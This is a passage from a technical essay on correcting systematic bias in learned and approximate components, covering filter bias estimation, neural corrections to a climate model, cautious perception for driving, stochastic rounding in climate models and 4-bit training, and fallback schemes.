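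This suggests that the injected errors should include some that the model can learn to produce, and that developers should keep measuring the grader's error on the model's newest answers. Developers can still compare finished models using a trusted reference, but each complete training run provides only one data point. With five runs per arm, they can reliably detect only differences of about 2s or more. The host also changes with every update, so developers need to repeat the tests throughout training.

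Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes far more runs than estimating an average. If a robot completes N independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/N, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials. Detecting a rise from one to two failures per 1,000 takes about 23,500 trials per arm. Extremes are also hard to test in climate modelling, where Zeman and Schär describe a study in which a test based on extremes was considerably less sensitive to software changes than one based on averages.

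Measuring offline error by situation and injecting noise and offsets in a simulator are still useful here. A plausible way to reduce the number of runs needed is to start many of them in dangerous situations, such as a strong crosswind on a curve, and weight the results by how often those situations occur. This works only for dangers the engineers have thought of.

People who adapt to a component become part of the host. A driver who notices that the car keeps to the left may nudge it back, while one who trusts it may stop watching the road. Offline measurements remain valid for the situations they cover, but deliberately adding errors on real roads could be dangerous. Drivers also remember the errors they have met, so testing the same person in both arms doesn't give a clean comparison.

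For these systems, the online comparison would have to be a randomized trial that treats each driver, rather than each drive, as one observation. Detecting a change of 0.25s would take about 250 drivers per arm, or more if drivers influence one another. Engineers would also need to repeat the trial after some months, because drivers' trust can change even when the software does not. Simulated people, like the patients in the glucose-meter study, allow much larger tests, but they react only in the ways their designers programmed.

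## Correcting bias or converting it into random error

Engineers can retrain a learned component that has a harmful bias, but this does not always remove the bias. For example, the 90 cloud networks that Lin and colleagues trained had similar biases despite their different designs. Engineers can also leave the component unchanged and subtract an estimate of the bias, add a learned correction, randomize a calculation so that its errors average to zero, or return to a trusted calculation whenever the error is likely to be large.

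### Estimating the bias

A filter tracks the state of a system by combining a model's prediction with a measurement. At each step, its estimate is the prediction plus a fraction K of the residual, which is the measurement minus the prediction. K is called the gain. Weather centres use the same principle to fit their forecasting models to observations, a process called data assimilation.

Most filters assume that the errors of both inputs average to zero. If they do not, the biases pass into the estimate, as Dee shows in *Bias and data assimilation*:

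**average error of the estimate = K × (bias of the measurement) + (1 − K) × (bias of the prediction)**

Changing the gain can reduce the bias, but doing so adds noise. Suppose the measurement has no bias and noise of 1, while the prediction has a bias of 1 and noise of 1. With a gain of 1, the filter doesn't use the prediction, which removes the bias and leaves a typical error of 1. The smallest typical error is 0.82, at a gain of 2/3, and it still includes a bias of 0.33. If the prediction had no bias, the smallest typical error would be 0.71.

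The remedy is to have the filter estimate the bias along with the other quantities it tracks. *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering* (Friedland, 1969) shows how to do this for a linear system with a constant, unknown bias. An ordinary filter runs as if there were no bias, and a separate calculation estimates the bias from that filter's residuals. The final estimate is the ordinary one plus a multiple of the estimated bias.

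The residuals do not show where the bias comes from, however. Take the simple loop again, with a known control action u, a constant push d on the system and a constant error c in the reading y:

**x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + d**

**y(t) = x(t) + c**

Replacing x with y − c in the upper equation gives

**y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + d + (1 − a)c**

The readings depend on d and c only through the sum d + (1 − a)c. With a = 0.9, a push of 0.1 and a perfect sensor produce the same readings as no push and a sensor that reads 1 too high. Neither more data nor different control actions can separate the two cases. In an accumulator, where a = 1, c drops out and the readings contain no information about the sensor's bias. This is also why integral action cannot remove a sensor's offset. An independent, unbiased measurement of x solves the problem, because the average difference between y and that measurement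 is c.

In data assimilation, the average residual is the observations' bias minus the model's bias, and correcting the wrong one makes the estimate worse. Suppose a model is 1 K too warm, a satellite is exact and the gain is 0.5. If the filter ignores the bias, its estimate is 0.5 K too warm. Attributing the bias to the model removes this error, but attributing it to the satellite makes the estimate 1 K too warm. Dee therefore suggests that ignoring a bias may be the safest option when its source is uncertain.

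He gives an example from ERA-40, an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather. A mistaken correction to one satellite's readings shifted temperatures in the stratosphere by about 1 K during 1975 and most of 1976.

The pattern of the residuals can sometimes point to the source of a bias. For one satellite channel, the residuals rose and fell with the seasons by about 3 K, with opposite timing in the two hemispheres. This suggested an error in the model, and independent research data confirmed it.

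*Bias correction in data assimilation* (Hersbach and Dee, 2014) describes how the ECMWF now updates the model's state and its estimates of the observations' biases together. This works best with some "anchor" observations that have no bias. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, 2023) finds, using a simplified model of the atmosphere, that anchors help only if the model's bias is similar where the anchors and the biased instruments measure. For example, if the model were 0.5 K too warm near weather balloons used as anchors but 2 K too warm over an ocean that only satellites observe, applying the 0.5 K correction over the ocean would make the satellites wrongly appear to read 1.5 K too low.

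Similarly, Cai and colleagues' correction for a grader's errors is only as good as the second grader that supplies the error rate.

### Learned corrections to a climate model

A learned correction can vary with the state of the system. *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates* (Bora, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a correction for EAMv2, the atmosphere component of a US Department of Energy climate model.

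They first simulated 2009 and 2010 while repeatedly nudging the model's winds, temperature and humidity towards ERA5, a more recent reconstruction of past weather. Each nudge showed how the model tends to go wrong in a particular state. They then trained networks to predict the average nudge over the next three hours from the model's current state. Finally, they ran the model without nudging from 2012 to 2016 and added a network's predicted correction every three hours.

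In short trials, adding a correction at every 30-minute step disrupted the model. Bora and colleagues attribute this to training data that did not include the model's reactions to the corrections.

All four networks tested ran stably for the full five years. Two of them reduced the typical error by 2 to 10 percent for most quantities and seasons. The other two made temperature and humidity in the upper air substantially less accurate. These two shared the same basic design, but one had about 0.2 million parameters and the other about 6.7 million. The larger one predicted the wind nudges better offline, but online it degraded upper-air temperature and humidity more than the smaller one did.

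A correction can reduce a bias without predicting every nudge accurately. The network with the best offline scores explained only about a fifth of the variation in the east-west wind nudges. But its map of the average nudges correlated at 0.93 with the true map, and the average nudge removes the systematic error.

Conditional bias was a problem at high altitude over the Arctic. The uncorrected model was too warm there in winter and too cold in summer, and these errors partly cancelled in the annual average. Three networks reduced the summer error but not the winter one, so the annual average became more biased.

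The networks also performed poorly in states that their two years of training data did not cover well. The improvements were much clearer when Bora and colleagues left out 2015 and 2016, which included a record El Niño. Because ERA5 is the reference, the networks learn any bias in ERA5 as part of the correction.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

While a car is driving, its control system cannot compare each camera reading with the truth. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, instead estimate which true states could have produced the reading. Their program passes the riskiest of these states to the controller. If the camera system reports a car 20 metres ahead but the true distance could be between 14 and 24 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 14 metres.

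To learn the range of possible states, they recorded about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states in a driving simulator under 20 kinds of weather. They then trained a Bayesian neural network on these pairs. The network's internal numbers are partly random, so repeated queries give a spread of answers.

They tested the method in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect readings, the car completed all 54 safely. With the camera system, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. Journeys with the correction took 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect readings.

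In the 12 remaining failures, the estimated range sometimes excluded the true state. The range included it for 91.2 percent of the test readings, but a scenario contains many readings, and a few misses at a bad moment can cause a crash.

The method's safety proof assumes that the range always includes the true value and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption fits the distance to the car ahead, because braking early is still safe if that car is further away. It fits lane position less well, because steering right is correct near the left line but would be dangerous if the car were actually near the right one.

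This method adds a deliberate bias towards caution rather than removing bias. That makes sense when the harm depends on a single moment and errors in one direction are much more dangerous than errors in the other.

### Rounding at random

Some biases come from a calculation that makes the same approximation every time. Replacing it with a random approximation that is correct on average turns the bias into random error. McICA does this for clouds, and stochastic rounding does it for arithmetic.

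Suppose a computer can store only whole numbers and has to add 0.3 repeatedly, starting from 0. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns 0.3 into 0, so the total stays at 0. Stochastic rounding rounds up with a probability equal to the fractional part, so 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, which gives an average of exactly 0.3.

| Additions | Exact total | Rounding to nearest | Stochastic rounding: average total | Stochastic rounding: typical error |
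|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 46 |

However, stochastic rounding can be wrong by almost a whole step in each operation, while rounding to nearest is never wrong by more than half a step. If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, stochastic rounding has twice the mean squared error of rounding to nearest (1/6 versus 1/12). The errors of rounding to nearest also average to zero in that case, so stochastic rounding only adds noise. Stochastic rounding helps when the same rounding error keeps recurring, as in the table.

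The survey *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for long sums in general. The worst-case error with rounding to nearest grows in proportion to the number of terms, whereas the error with stochastic rounding grows, with high probability, only in proportion to the square root of that number.

### Climate models with fewer digits

Climate models usually store each number in 64 bits. Using 16 would save time and energy, but rounding can then erase small changes. Paxton, Chantry and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision*, demonstrated this with a simulation of heat spreading down through 60 metres of soil. The soil starts at 273 K and the surface stays at 280 K.

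In the standard 16-bit format, numbers near 273 are 0.25 apart. One metre down, the soil should warm by about 0.009 K in the first half-hour step. Rounding to nearest returns the temperature to 273 K every time, so the soil at that depth never warms. With stochastic rounding, the temperature has about a 1 in 28 chance of rising by 0.25 K. In the 100-year simulation, heat then spread much as it did with 64 bits, though with visible noise. Paxton and colleagues point out that a longer time step would also have avoided the problem.

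Kimpson, Paxton and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Change Modelling at Reduced Float Precision with Stochastic Rounding*, tested a simplified global atmosphere model over 100 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They made five runs with each number format and compared the results with 64-bit runs. The table shows the average errors:

| Format | Surface temperature, K | Precipitation, mm per 6 hours |
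|---|---|---|
| Single precision, rounding to nearest | +0.0002 | −0.00008 |
| Half precision, rounding to nearest | −0.035 | −0.011 |
| Half precision, stochastic rounding | +0.018 | −0.0008 |

Stochastic rounding halved the size of the temperature error and reduced the precipitation error by a factor of about 14. Single precision was still much more accurate.

Kimpson and colleagues traced part of the bias to a step that turns monthly surface temperatures into daily ones. Rounding to nearest produced a fixed error in places where the answer should have been zero. Stochastic rounding produced errors there on individual days, but they averaged to zero. The sea temperatures came from another model's simulation, so the experiment could not show how the ocean would respond to the remaining errors.

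### Training neural networks with four bits

A training algorithm calculates a gradient, which lists how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the model's error. In a common 4-bit format, the only available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and each group of numbers shares a scale that usually maps its largest entry to 6. Rounding to nearest sets anything below 0.25 to zero, so a gradient entry is lost if it is less than about 1/24 of the largest in its group. If this happens at every step, the corresponding adjustable number never changes. *Quartet II* (2026) explains that a consistent bias in the gradient can keep moving the model in the wrong direction.

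In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) used stochastic rounding for the gradients of a 12-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model scored 62.58 percent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for a model trained in 8-bit precision. Switching off stochastic rounding partway through made training worse, as did removing any of the method's three other techniques.

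NVIDIA rounded to nearest when calculating the model's outputs, because stochastic rounding increases the error there. Gradient errors can average out over many training updates, but a single output depends on the errors in that one calculation.

*Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) measured how much the variance added by stochastic rounding reduced accuracy in a small, already trained language model. At most of the precisions tested, this variance explained essentially all of the lost accuracy, and any remaining bias was too small to detect.

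Stochastic rounding can also make training worse. *MuonQ* (2026) used 4 bits to store information that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next, and stochastic rounding raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 40.93 to 42.99. The method already included a step to limit the build-up of errors, so there may have been little bias left to remove.

Noise also matters more late in training, when gradients are small. El Arar and colleagues report that switching to higher precision at the end can help.

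In practice, stochastic rounding is often slightly biased. With only two random bits, the available probabilities are multiples of a quarter, so a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.25, and 1,000 additions of 0.3 give 250 on average instead of 300. El Arar and colleagues recommend setting the number of random bits close to half the base-2 logarithm of the number of terms, or about 10 bits for a million terms. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the rounding is unbiased only between neighbouring values, so numbers beyond the largest available value still cause bias. According to *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026), bias also returns if the program can round the data in more than one format and keeps whichever result is closer to the original.

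Generating random numbers takes time as well. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) found that the extra time can make 8-bit training slower than 16-bit training. Sharing each random number among several gradient entries saved time but made the model less accurate until the researchers added a correction.

### Randomizing an emulator's error

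Stochastic rounding needs a more precise result to round, and McICA needs samples whose average is correct. An emulator provides neither, so adding noise to its output would leave its bias unchanged.

Occasional runs of the original scheme could supply the missing information. Suppose the host system runs the original with probability p at each step and, when it does, takes the original's output minus the emulator's, multiplies it by 1/p, and adds the result to the emulator's output. The average output then equals the original's. If the emulator's error is always e, the corrected output has random error with a standard deviation of e√((1−p)/p).

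With p at 1 percent, the noise is about 10 times as large as the bias it replaces. Averaged over about 100 uses, it shrinks to the size of that bias. But the noise comes in rare, large errors, each 99 times the size of the original error and in the opposite direction. Moving air might mix these errors away, but the land surface in Pincus and Stevens's global experiments could not tolerate very large random errors.

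### Returning to the original calculation

A fallback scheme uses the original calculation only where the emulator is likely to fail. A second network receives the same inputs as the emulator and predicts the size of the emulator's error. If the predicted error is above a set limit, the host system runs the original calculation for that column of air.

*Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance in operational reforecast* (Jing, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two related designs that Song and colleagues developed for radiation in 2021. One used an extra network to predict errors in the heating rate, and the other estimated the emulator's uncertainty from the amount of cloud. Both significantly reduced forecast errors.

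The speed-up depends on how often the original scheme runs. If an emulator is ten times as fast as the original and the error check takes almost no time, falling back to the original in 5 percent of columns reduces the speed-up from 10 to 6.7, and falling back in 20 percent reduces it to 3.3.

A fallback scheme removes large errors but leaves small ones, including a constant bias below the limit. It can also create a bias. Suppose an emulator's error is +0.1 in 98 percent of cases and −4.9 in the other 2 percent, so that the average is zero. If the fallback removes all the large errors, the average becomes +0.098.

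The error-predicting network can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, where the emulator is most likely to be wrong. Engineers could use each fallback as a new training example for both networks, much as DAgger uses an expert's corrections.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the bias | An unbiased measurement and an assumption about how the bias varies | Random error and any bias that does not fit the assumption |
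| Learned correction | Reference data covering the states the system will reach | Bias in unfamiliar states and any bias in the reference |
| Acting on the riskiest state | A range that includes the true state and a way to rank risks | A deliberate bias towards caution |
| Randomizing the approximation | A more precise result, or samples that are correct on average | More random error |
| Fallback | A trusted calculation that can run on demand and a good prediction of the error | Errors below the limit, including constant ones |

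In the lane-keeping example, occasional exact positions from surveyed road markers would let a filter remove the network's 3 cm offset. But correlated noise caused most of the time the car spent over the line, and subtracting a constant would not reduce that noise. Switching to another sensor could help if something measurable, such as glare in the image, indicated when the network's error was likely to be large.
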